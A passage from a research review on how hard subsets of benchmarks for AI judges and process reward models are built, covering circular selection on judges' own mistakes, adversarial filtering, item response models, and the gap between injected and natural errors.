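The "low-severity" subset must consist mostly of serious errors by the benchmark's own labels, because the full test set has only 174 chains labelled minor or moderate. Even if all 174 passed the other filters, at least 526 of the 700 chains in the hard subset (75%) would be labelled major or critical.

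### Ranking errors by rule, by model and by human success

A rule takes little effort to apply and gives the same result every time. MedPRMBench has a rule that rates how obvious an error is, based on how many steps are faulty and where they are. The builders used it to give the most obvious cases less weight during construction, but not to choose the hard subset. It would probably be a better criterion for that subset than severity, though it ignores the wording of the error. It would give the thousandfold dose error and the penicillin error the same rating if they occurred at the same place in chains of equal length.

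A model can consider the wording of an error when rating it, but the rating depends on the model's own abilities. For Socratic-PRMBench, Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only reasoning chains that looked plausible but contained an error of the intended type. Three volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time on average. Gemini could approve a chain only if it recognized the error, so this filter may remove the errors that are hardest to see. Gemini was also one of the judges tested, which may have given it an advantage.

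Models can rate severity too. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had several models label each flaw they found as neutral, minor, major or fatal, but did not test whether the labels were accurate. A judge that rates only the flaws it finds leaves the ones it misses unrated, and a hard subset needs those.

The most direct measure of an error's subtlety is how often people find it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested 50 people recruited from university classes. The researchers took correct GPT-5 solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic questions, inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into each of 42 traces, and checked every edit by hand. Each participant looked for errors in one problem presented in six formats, some with an error and some without.

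| Format of the reasoning | Inserted error located | Sound traces wrongly flagged | Share who preferred the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| One chain chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Answer with little or no reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
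| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between flawed and sound traces, so small differences in the table mean little. The formats also had different mixes of questions, and only the subproblem and template formats had errors in factual questions. But those two formats are 38 points apart, so the mix is unlikely to explain the whole range. The layout of the reasoning seems to strongly affect how easily people find an error.

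People's opinions of a format are a poor guide to how well they find errors with it. Most participants preferred a plan followed by a solution, which was among the worst formats for locating errors. More people said errors were easiest to locate with subproblems (13) than with plain steps (10), although participants had done slightly better with plain steps and raised far fewer false alarms. For builders who want to know how subtle an error is, asking people to find it is therefore more reliable than asking them to rate it.

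Measuring how often people find each error is expensive. Having 20 people check each of 700 chains would take 14,000 judgements, and if half of the 20 found an error, the standard error of its detection rate would still be 11 percentage points. Medical chains would require physicians as readers. Builders could instead test a few hundred errors and use the results to check whether a rule or a model's rating predicts which errors people miss. Lim and colleagues did not grade the severity of their errors, so their study cannot show whether people overlook mild errors more often than serious ones.

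### The errors that low-severity ranking leaves out

Filling a subset from the least severe errors upward leaves out the most severe errors that pass the other filters, even if judges rarely notice them. Missing these errors does the most harm. Suppose a judge misses 40% of mild errors, which each do 1 unit of harm, and 10% of severe errors, which each do 100. With 100 errors of each kind, the missed mild errors do 40 units of harm and the missed severe ones do 1,000. A test made only of mild errors would cover the kind this judge misses more often, but only 40 of the 1,040 units of harm.

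The trained PRM's results suggest that this is a practical concern. It missed 31% of neglected safety checks, which can include failures to rule out a life-threatening condition or notice a dangerous drug interaction. A rule that favors low-severity errors will tend to discard such cases. Builders could avoid this by choosing the least noticeable errors within each severity level and reporting recall for each level. With that approach, MedPRMBench would need many more minor and moderate errors than its test set now contains.

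## Subsets chosen from judges' own mistakes, and subsets built without them

Pass rates and severity scores are only indirect signs that an error is hard to find. A more direct method is to run several judges on every item and keep the items they get wrong. The subset is certain to look hard for those judges, but their scores are low partly because the items were chosen for being ones they got wrong.

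### Why selecting on mistakes is circular

Suppose judges A and B each get 90% of 1,000 items right, and their mistakes are random, so a second run would produce different ones. The subset's builder runs judge A on all the items and keeps the 100 it got wrong.

| Judge | All 1,000 items | The 100 items A got wrong | The same 100 items on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | About 90% |
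| B | 90% | About 90% | About 90% |

The 100 items are no harder than the other 900. Judge A scores zero only because the builder chose items that A had gotten wrong, and judge B's lead would disappear if the builder ran A again.

Using both judges to select items treats them equally but puts both at a disadvantage against any other judge. If the builder keeps every item that either judge missed, about 190 items remain, and A and B each score 47%. A third judge of the same quality that was not used for selection would score 90%.

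Judges' mistakes are partly random and partly the result of lasting weaknesses, which other judges may share. A subset chosen from these mistakes is therefore probably harder than average, but less hard than it looks from the scores of the judges used to select it.

### Two hard subsets of the same benchmark

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues made one hard subset from judges' mistakes and another without using those mistakes. Their benchmark, JudgeReva, has 2,092 pairs of short answers to questions in medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and judges pick the better answer in each pair.

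GPT-4o wrote the worse answer in each pair and inserted one error in it. The error is one of four types: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, a claim without its proper hedges, or a missing condition, such as an exception to a legal rule. Each type appears 523 times.

In a separate call, GPT-4o rated the subtlety of each error from 1 to 5, and it rewrote the answer up to three times if the rating was below 4. The average rating was 3.82, and about a fifth of the answers never reached 4. The ratings only weakly predicted which errors the judges would miss. The rank correlation between subtlety and the judges' success was about −0.12.

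The first hard subset contains the 245 pairs that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to modify a sample of about 288 pairs by adding a minor flaw to the better answer and one or two true statements to the worse one. It succeeded on 139 pairs. The judges' mistakes did not affect which pairs were chosen, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the seven judges.

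| Judge | Missed pairs, overall | Hardened pairs, overall | Missed pairs, invented facts | Hardened pairs, invented facts | Missed pairs, omissions | Hardened pairs, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.7% | 76.3% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 59.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 70.1% | 82.2% | 76.9% | 70.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 74% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 66.7% | 61.5% | 38.3% |
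| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 73% | 72.3% | 76.3% | 71.8% | 56.4% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | About 62% | 68.3% | 57.2% | 56.4% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | About 49% | 59.7% | 40.5% | 42.3% | 64.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | About 27% | 51.1% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 62.8% | 51.7% |

Li and colleagues give the overall score on the missed pairs only for Sonnet and Haiku. GPT-4o-mini's score is calculated from another figure they publish, and the scores for the other four judges are averages of their scores by error type. For Sonnet, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, that average differs from the overall score by at most 3.5 points.

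The gap between the best and worst judges is 63 points on the missed pairs and 25 on the hardened ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 27% on the 245 missed pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A score that low is a typical sign of selection on mistakes, and most of the subset is pairs that GPT-4o-mini itself got wrong.

These mistakes also determined the subset's mix of error types. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o-mini correctly judged 67% of the pairs with invented facts, compared with 88% to 95% for the other types. Invented facts make up 62% of the missed pairs but 28% of the hardened ones. If the missed pairs had the same mix of errors as the hardened ones, GPT-4o-mini would have scored about 43% on them. So more than half of its gain on the hardened pairs probably comes from the difference in error types.

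Sonnet's fall from 89.7% to 76.3% is harder to interpret. The hardened pairs may be more difficult for a strong judge. Some of their labels may also be doubtful, because the judge has to weigh a minor flaw in one answer against a supposedly larger one in the other. Li and colleagues do not report having people check which answer was still better.

Selecting the pairs that judges missed only magnifies the differences between those judges, although the hard subsets are presented as a way to tell high-scoring judges apart. The subset keeps every mistake the selecting judges made but cuts the number of pairs from 2,092 to 245, which multiplies each judge's error rate by 8.5. Two such judges with 25 and 48 mistakes would score 98.8% and 97.7% on the full set, and 89.8% and 80.4% on the subset. Their order cannot change, and the larger gap comes from the same 23 extra mistakes.

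This arithmetic is exact for the verdicts used in the selection. The published scores differ slightly because they also include verdicts with the answers in the opposite order. The better answer always came first in the selection run, so a judge that tends to favor the first answer would have contributed fewer mistakes.

Looking only at correct verdicts can also mislead. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the judges' explanations identified the planted error, but only where the verdict was right. On the missed pairs, GPT-4o-mini's explanations passed this check 75.0% of the time and Sonnet's 85.7%. If wrong verdicts are counted as failures, the rates are 20.3% and 76.9%.

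### Overall accuracy and missing conditions

On the missed pairs, Haiku beat Sonnet by 11.3 points at noticing omissions, even though Sonnet was the better judge overall. On the hardened pairs, Sonnet was 3.4 points ahead, but those pairs include only 30 omissions, so neither judge has a clear lead.

The gap might still be real. Sonnet got 86% of the full benchmark's 523 omissions right and Haiku 93%, a difference well beyond sampling error. But the gap may not extend to the hardened pairs, which pose a different problem. A judge may mark the better answer down for the minor flaw added to it, and may also credit the worse answer for its extra true statements. Five of the seven judges scored below 40% on omissions in the hardened pairs, so they usually chose the answer with the missing condition.

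Overall accuracy does not predict sensitivity to omissions on either subset. On the hardened pairs, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini did best on omissions, though they ranked fifth and last overall. The rank correlation between overall and omission accuracy was −0.33. With seven judges, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about half the time, so it does not show that better judges are worse at noticing omissions.

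### When another model writes the errors

Even when a subset is selected without using judges' mistakes, its builders must still choose which model writes the errors. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the questions, 50 for each type of error. They kept the correct answers, the instructions and GPT-4o's subtlety check the same. The new answers had an average subtlety score of 3.88, close to the original 3.82.

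All seven judges did worse on Claude's errors of every type, by an average of 17.8 points. On invented facts, Llama-3.3-70B fell by 40 points, GPT-4o by 38 and Sonnet by 22. The subtlety ratings evidently didn't reflect most of what made Claude's errors harder. GPT-4o, which gave the ratings, was also one of the weaker judges and may have been unable to see the difference.

The judges' order was mostly the same on both sets. The rank correlation was 1.00 for invented facts, 0.91 for reversed logic and 0.84 for overclaims, but only 0.25 for omissions. The judges' scores on Claude's omissions were all within 10 points of each other, so small changes could reorder them. Sonnet, the strongest judge overall, came last on these omissions even though it had written them, while GPT-4o-mini tied for first.

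Judges showed little sign of benefiting from having written the errors themselves. GPT-4o ranked sixth of seven on the original JudgeReva, and its score fell about as much as the unrelated Llama model's when Claude took over writing the errors. Sonnet had the smallest drop of any judge on invented facts, but it was also the best at judging them before the change.

A judge's absolute score on injected errors therefore depends heavily on which model wrote them. If one hard subset has errors from GPT-4o and another has errors from Claude, a 20-point difference between judges tested on different subsets may not reflect any difference in the judges' ability.

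### Adversarial filtering

Builders of language tests have selected items that models get wrong since at least 2018, when Zellers and colleagues released SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense. This practice, called adversarial filtering, removes the items that a chosen "adversary" model answers easily. HellaSwag used the same method in 2019 with stronger adversaries. In other tests, such as ANLI and AdversarialQA, people wrote questions while a model answered them, and were rewarded for the ones it got wrong.

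WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference, introduced a widely used filtering method called AFLite. A model first turns each item into a list of numbers that represents its content. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and removes the items that most of them classify correctly. It repeats this until few easy items are left.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used AFLite with 18 different adversaries to filter four tests. The filtered tests were harder for almost all the models, and stronger adversaries made them harder still. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

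The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to another. Some reordering is inevitable when every score is close to chance, but a model trained from the same base as the adversary usually fell several places and never rose. Reuse of the same answers doesn't fully explain this, because Phang and colleagues trained the evaluated models separately from the adversaries.

Their filter also favored items with disputed labels. On the two tests where five people had labeled each item, filtering with stronger adversaries left items on which people agreed less. Some of these items may have been difficult and others mislabeled, as with the questions that a probe model fails every time.

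Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why taking part in a filter can lower a model's score on the items that are kept. Suppose four models attempt each item, and the builder keeps it if fewer than two of them solve it. A model's result affects the decision only when exactly one of the other three has solved the item. The builder then keeps the item if the model fails and removes it if the model succeeds. The model's score on the kept items is therefore the same as or lower than it would be if an outside model had taken its place in the filter.

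This is true of any such threshold, including JudgeReva's rule that at least one judge must be wrong, as long as the answers used for voting are also the ones scored. On the coding test BigCodeBench, where the rule keeps tasks that fewer than half the models solve, the penalty averaged 4.1 points for a member of an eight-model panel and 0.4 points with 96 models.

Some of the penalty remains when the model produces new answers. When Justin Li let models vote with their answers to one version of the coding prompts and scored their answers to another version, the penalty was about a third as large. Scoring a panel's voters on a fresh run would probably remove much of the bias, but not all of it.

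When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, that family's non-voting models also scored about 0.7 points lower, relative to comparable models from other families, than with a more varied panel. This effect is much smaller than the one Phang and colleagues found with a single adversary, though the two studies used different models and filters.

A filter built with one model can also leave in cues that a better model can use. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian court appointments and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone. With the questions hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining items, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5%. Similarly, a test builder who uses a weak judge to remove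 obvious errors may leave many that a stronger judge can detect immediately.

### Judge benchmarks built from failures

LLMBar, from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), tests whether judges prefer an answer that follows the instructions over one that merely looks good. To build its adversarial set, the researchers had four judges based on ChatGPT compare each pair of answers in both orders. They discarded a pair if most of the eight verdicts were right, and checked the remaining pairs by hand. Human experts agreed on 95% of a sample from this set.

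ChatGPT-based judges scored near or below chance on the filtered set. Zeng and colleagues note that the filter makes the set harder for ChatGPT than for other models. But judges based on Llama 2, which was not used in the filtering, also did little better than chance, so the filter had selected errors that other weak judges missed.

The selection can also affect other benchmarks. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, included all 319 of these pairs in the "Chat Hard" section of RewardBench, where they make up 70% of the items. A ChatGPT score on that section would include the same disadvantage, even though Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues did no such filtering.

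*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which tests judges of answers about pictures, used a stricter selection rule. It kept only the pairs that four small models all misjudged, taking each model's majority verdict from three attempts. It applied this filter to general questions and to tests of whether a judge notices false details, but not to the reasoning questions.

| Judge | Connection to the filter | False details, filtered | General, filtered | Reasoning, unfiltered |
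|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Voted | 19.1% | 31.6% | 51.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B-ov | A close relative voted | 20.1% | 32.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | A smaller relative voted | 32.8% | 38.1% | 58.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | None | 22.4% | 28.0% | 56.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | None | 41.1% | 35.6% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 72.5% | 50.8% | 64.2% |

Qwen2-VL-72B and the much smaller InternVL2-8B scored almost the same on the unfiltered reasoning questions, but InternVL2-8B was 8 points ahead on false details. The filter may have lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score because a related Qwen model voted in it. But Phi-3.5-Vision, which had no relative in the filter, scored nearly as low as the Qwen model that voted, so the gap may instead reflect different abilities.

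The filter found pairs that are also difficult for models not used in the filtering. Gemini models scored far lower on the filtered pairs than on randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, where they scored above 95%. The filter also selected many unusable pairs. Of the 3,785 pairs that all four models misjudged, human reviewers kept only 932, after removing those with wrong labels, ambiguous choices, poor images or questions that needed too much expertise.

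*DatBench* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of image understanding. On the chart questions in ChartQAPro, all the models failed the same 693 questions, and a judge model flagged 335 of those as ambiguous, wrongly labeled or unreadable at the available resolution. Unanimous failure is therefore a useful way to choose which items people should check.

Some builders select questions by a model's failures in answering rather than in judging. *JudgeBench* (2024) pairs a right and a wrong answer by the same model, so it can use only questions that the model answers inconsistently. Of 1,400 general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 233. The benchmark keeps the two models' answers in separate sets, so researchers can compare a judge's results on questions it answers inconsistently itself with its results on questions another model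 answers inconsistently.

*ViLBench* (2025) compares how well six models do on picture questions when they judge individual steps and when they judge only final answers. It keeps the questions where judging steps has the largest advantage. Even if the two methods were equally good, judging steps would do better on some questions by chance, and this selection would favor those questions. The six models' better results from judging steps on the chosen questions are therefore weak evidence that it is the better method.

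### Held-out judges and item response models

The simplest remedy is to select items using one group of judges and score a different group on them. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses this design for ordinary benchmarks. It divides the models by owner, selects questions using one half's results, and scores the other half on those questions. Dividing by owner matters because models from the same company may share weaknesses, so the halves would not be fully independent if a company had models in both.

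JudgeReva's verdicts are public, so anyone could try this without running a model. To compare Sonnet with GPT-4o, an analyst could select the pairs missed by Llama or either Gemini model, leaving out Haiku and GPT-4o-mini because they are related to the models being compared. This would remove the direct circularity, but it would leave fewer pairs, and each comparison would need its own subset.

Another approach is to estimate difficulty with item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes its simplest form, the Rasch model. In this model, each judge has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct verdict is 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)). A judge has a 50% chance of getting an item right if its ability equals the item's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit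 higher.

The Rasch model can estimate difficulty even when different judges have seen different items, because it accounts for differences in the judges' abilities. But the estimate is still circular if the same verdicts determine both an item's difficulty and the judge's score. The model also needs many judges. When every judge has seen every item, the estimated difficulty depends only on how many judges got the item right, so with seven judges the model sorts items just as a count of mistakes would. The 1,847 JudgeReva pairs that no judge got wrong would all look equally easy, and the model could not give them a finite difficulty.

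Fitted difficulties can also help find bad items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags 6 of 165 questions in the science test GPQA Diamond because their answer patterns suggest a wrong label. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply a related model to seven judges to measure separately how stable a judge's ratings are when the prompt changes and how well they match human ratings.

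A small hard subset may be too small to fit these models reliably. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares 15 filters based on pass rates and fitted difficulty, and checks whether a Rasch model fitted to the kept items can predict held-out results. Some of the narrowest filters left between 30 and 84 items, and on those the model predicted worse than a baseline that ignored ability and difficulty. JudgeReva's 139 hardened pairs are not many more, and only 30 of them test omissions.

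## Injected errors compared with errors that models and people make

A judge's score on injected errors is useful mainly if it predicts how well the judge finds natural errors, the ones that models and people make on their own. The direct way to check is to test the same judge on both kinds. Few studies seem to do this, and in the ones described here the two sets of errors also differ in subject, source or scoring. Judges seem to rank in roughly the same order on both kinds, but the gap between two judges' scores can be much larger on one kind than on the other.

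### The same judges on both kinds of error

Failure attribution means finding the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. AFTraj, a benchmark for this task, has 108 test runs with an injected error and 55 in which the agent failed without one. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, scored the same methods on both groups.

| Method | Injected errors found | Natural errors found |
|---|---|---|
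| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal activity | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| Classifier that sees only the words of the current step | 65.7% | 20.0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek each found 30 of the 55 natural errors, but DeepSeek scored 16 points higher on injected ones. The two trained classifiers did better than both prompted judges on injected errors but worse than both on natural errors.

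Some of this difference probably comes from the subject matter, because all the coding failures are injected and most natural failures are in agentic tasks. Among the 68 agentic failures, the word classifier's advantage on injected errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, which could be due to chance with so few runs. Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate test on 468 agentic failures. The words of a step helped a classifier find injected errors (64.2%, compared with 44.6% from the step's role, position, length and layout), but not natural ones (58.1% compared with 63.1%).

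The MedPRMBench paper by Zheng and colleagues lists the scores of ten PRMs on both PRMBench, which has injected errors, and ProcessBench, which has natural ones. The table shows six of these PRMs.

| PRM | PRMBench (injected) | ProcessBench (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.1 |
| PURE-PRM-7B | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| MedPRMBench's own PRM | 64.3 | 55.3 |
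| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |

Across all ten PRMs, the rank correlation between PRMBench and ProcessBench scores is about 0.83, so a PRM that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the other. But the top four on PRMBench score within 1.2 points of each other on that benchmark, while their ProcessBench scores range from 42 to 73. The benchmarks also use different problems, solution writers and scoring rules, so injection may not be the reason for this difference.

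*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on two sets of radiology reports, one with natural errors marked by experts and the other with errors injected by GPT-4.1. On the injected errors, the judges found most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. This weakness was less apparent on the natural errors, where the judges' counts agreed with the experts' about equally well for false and missing findings (rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.59).

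### Errors by students and by models imitating students

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared human errors with model errors. They collected 224 handwritten answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems, and experts marked each answer step by step. They then prompted various models to solve the same problems as a student would, and experts marked the resulting 224 solutions in the same way. Four judges graded both sets using the reference solutions and marking schemes.

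| Judge | Mean squared error, students | Mean squared error, models | Off by 2 marks or more, students | Off by 2 marks or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Every judge graded the students' work less accurately than the models' solutions, although the difference was small for DeepSeek. No judge matched the experts' marks on more than 38% of the student answers. Vague marking schemes cannot explain the judges' errors, because a second human grader gave the same mark as the first on 82% of a sample of 50 student answers and never differed by two marks or more.

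The models made the mistakes in their solutions themselves, so this is not a comparison of injected and natural errors. It is still relevant because models also write most injected errors. How much it matters depends on whether the judge grades homework, which contains human errors, or supplies a reward for training a model, whose work contains model errors.

Mao and colleagues think the judges struggle because students' reasoning is less predictable. A small Qwen model gave the students' next steps an average likelihood score of 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the models' steps. The students' errors were also more varied than the models' errors, which formed tight clusters. Rewriting the solutions in a different style did not close the gap.

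The gap in marks may exaggerate the gap in error detection. The team examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two marks. In 26, the judge and the experts disagreed about how severe an error was, and the judge often gave credit for work that followed from a wrong calculation. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. It may have detected many of these errors but penalized them less than the experts did.

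Each error can also look realistic even when the set as a whole is not. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written programs for students' work and rated the models' errors as more plausible than real ones. But wrong conditions and wrong boundaries made up 68% of the models' errors, while 28% of the real submissions fit none of the named error types. Asking reviewers whether each edit looks reasonable, as PRMBench's builders did, would not reveal this difference.

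Filters can make the mix of errors even less natural. Theron had Claude Opus 5.5 check solutions by four open models, which gives a rough estimate of how often natural errors leave the answer unchanged. The judge found an error in 2,017 solutions, and 231 of them (11%) still reached the right answer. An answer-invariant subset would leave out the other 89%. The models solved these problems only some of the time, so the share could differ on other problems.

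### Hard tests made from natural errors

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify*, a difficult test for judges, without injecting errors. They object that injected errors may not represent the ones models make, and that PRMBench's edited solutions are not natural text. They chose 80 problems from ten mathematics olympiads, all from 2024 or later, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. The test is difficult because the problems are hard and the models solving them are strong. Also, 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems such as proofs, so the judge usually has no short answer to compare.

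Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and found 42% of the steps faulty. Their strict standard also counted a step as faulty if it lacked sufficient support or built on an earlier mistake. The labelling took over 500 hours, about two and a half per solution.

Hard2Verify uses "balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps a judge catches and the share of correct steps it accepts. This score does not depend on the mix of faulty and correct steps. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 85.8, Claude Sonnet 4 60.4 and GPT-4.1 24.7. The weaker judges accepted almost every step. Process reward models (PRMs) also did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify at finding the first error, a task that both benchmarks score in the same way. Natural errors therefore vary greatly in difficulty, and a judge that does well on one set of them may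 fail on another.

The team behind *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues, published newer scores in August 2026.

| Judge | Balanced F1 on Hard2Verify |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.1, and the prompt may be one reason. Wang and colleagues told judges to report only specific, well-grounded defects, which probably makes them flag fewer steps. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, caught only 62.5% of the faulty steps, although 81.7% of its flags were right. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher with the original prompt (85.3), almost the same as GPT-5 a year earlier.

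DeltaBench, the other benchmark Wang and colleagues used, has 1,236 reasoning traces on science, coding and general reasoning. It is difficult largely because the judge has to locate errors in traces much longer than ProcessBench's. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) cites both benchmarks as evidence that finding errors in reasoning is still difficult, even for strong PRMs and critics.

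### What editing leaves behind

An injected error can be easy to find for reasons unrelated to the mistake itself. Editing can leave at least four kinds of trace.

| Trace | Example | How to exploit it without following the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Change of style | The edited step uses different words from its neighbours | Flag the step with the most suspicious wording |
| Visible seam | The agent's written reasoning stops at the error | Flag the last step that has any reasoning |
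| Favoured position | Most of the errors are in the final step | Always flag the final step |
| Later step that no longer fits | "168 people" appears just above a division of 138 by 40 | Flag a number that differs from the one in the next step |

In an October 2026 audit, Xu and Gao found the first three in Who&When Pro, a benchmark of agent runs with injected errors. Its builders inject an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then letting the run continue. In runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household tasks, the steps after the injected error have no written reasoning, so picking the last step with reasoning locates the error in 310 of 311 runs.

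The wording also reveals the error. A simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without seeing the task or the other steps, found all 311 ALFAgent errors. GPT-4.1, which saw the whole run, found only 58.8% of them. The classifier's most telling words included "already", "so" and "now". On runs by another agent, smolagents, where the reasoning continues past the error, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors using the reasoning text alone.

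The position of the error is a weaker but still useful clue. Across the benchmark's eight text-based agents, always choosing the last or second-to-last step, whichever worked better for that agent, was right in 51.4% of 6,257 runs. On video tasks, always choosing the final step was right 63.3% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 (59.8%).

The word classifier may be detecting obvious mistakes as well as traces of editing. In one run, the agent has to find a cellphone but picks up a CD, explaining that the two are "functionally the same kind of small handheld media device". A careful reader might find that suspicious without knowing that anyone had edited the run. Xu and Gao acknowledge that they cannot separate obvious mistakes from traces of editing.

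They tested whether judges rely on the seam by adding plausible reasoning to every step after the error. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0, and neither model switched any of its correct answers to the new last step. Two small Qwen models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels had scored at least 99.7%, but the added text lowered their accuracy by 31 to 99 points. Judges that are only prompted therefore seem to make little use of the seam, while judges trained on injected errors can come to depend on it.

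This is a concern for the PRM trained on MedPRMBench, which scores 11 points above the best prompted judge on errors made by the same process. It caught 81.3% of faulty steps in chains based on expert-written explanations and 69.1% in model-written chains. Zheng and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the PRM does more than recognize altered machine-written text. But models made the edits in both groups, and their wording may stand out more in an expert's prose. The expert-based chains may also be easier to check, since four of six prompted critics did better on them.

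The fourth trace gives a judge a legitimate reason to object, but it still makes the test less realistic. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through their later steps.

Test builders could run simple rules and word classifiers on their hard subsets. If one of these finds most of the errors, they can separately report the judges' accuracy on the remaining cases.

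### Planted bugs in software

Programmers have long used a similar method, called mutation testing, to check their tests. They make many copies of a program, each with a small deliberate bug, such as "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". They run the test suite on each copy and count how many bugs it catches. They can use this count to judge how well the suite catches real bugs only if tests that catch planted bugs also catch real ones.

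*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared planted and natural bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The OpenAI team paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The team used these bugs to train a critic called CriticGPT. The natural bugs were ones reviewers had already noticed during ordinary work on ChatGPT's training data.

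The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. The natural bugs were easier to find partly because a person had already caught every bug in that set. A set of natural errors is therefore also selected, and it can leave out the errors that human reviewers miss.

A version of CriticGPT without an added search procedure missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT, but its reviews of natural bugs could be less thorough. McAleese and colleagues attribute the less thorough reviews to CriticGPT's greater caution and ChatGPT's larger training budget. On natural bugs, CriticGPT was better than a ChatGPT model trained on a similar budget at both finding bugs and avoiding false alarms.

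Training on planted bugs also seems to have helped critics catch natural ones. In automated evaluations, critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both sets of bugs. The team still lists the difference between planted and natural bugs as a key limitation. They also trained models to detect altered code. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better, so the edits left some trace.

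In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) apply mutation testing to judges of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. They have models write their reasoning as structured records, so a program can insert an exact error, such as a deleted step or a reversed verdict. They use 13 kinds of edit, grouped into eight categories.

Before testing the judges, the researchers checked whether these categories match real errors. Six models produced 3,000 records with no injected errors, and three other models listed any flaws they found, without being given the categories. They reported 41,365 flaws, and all but 21 fitted one of the eight categories.

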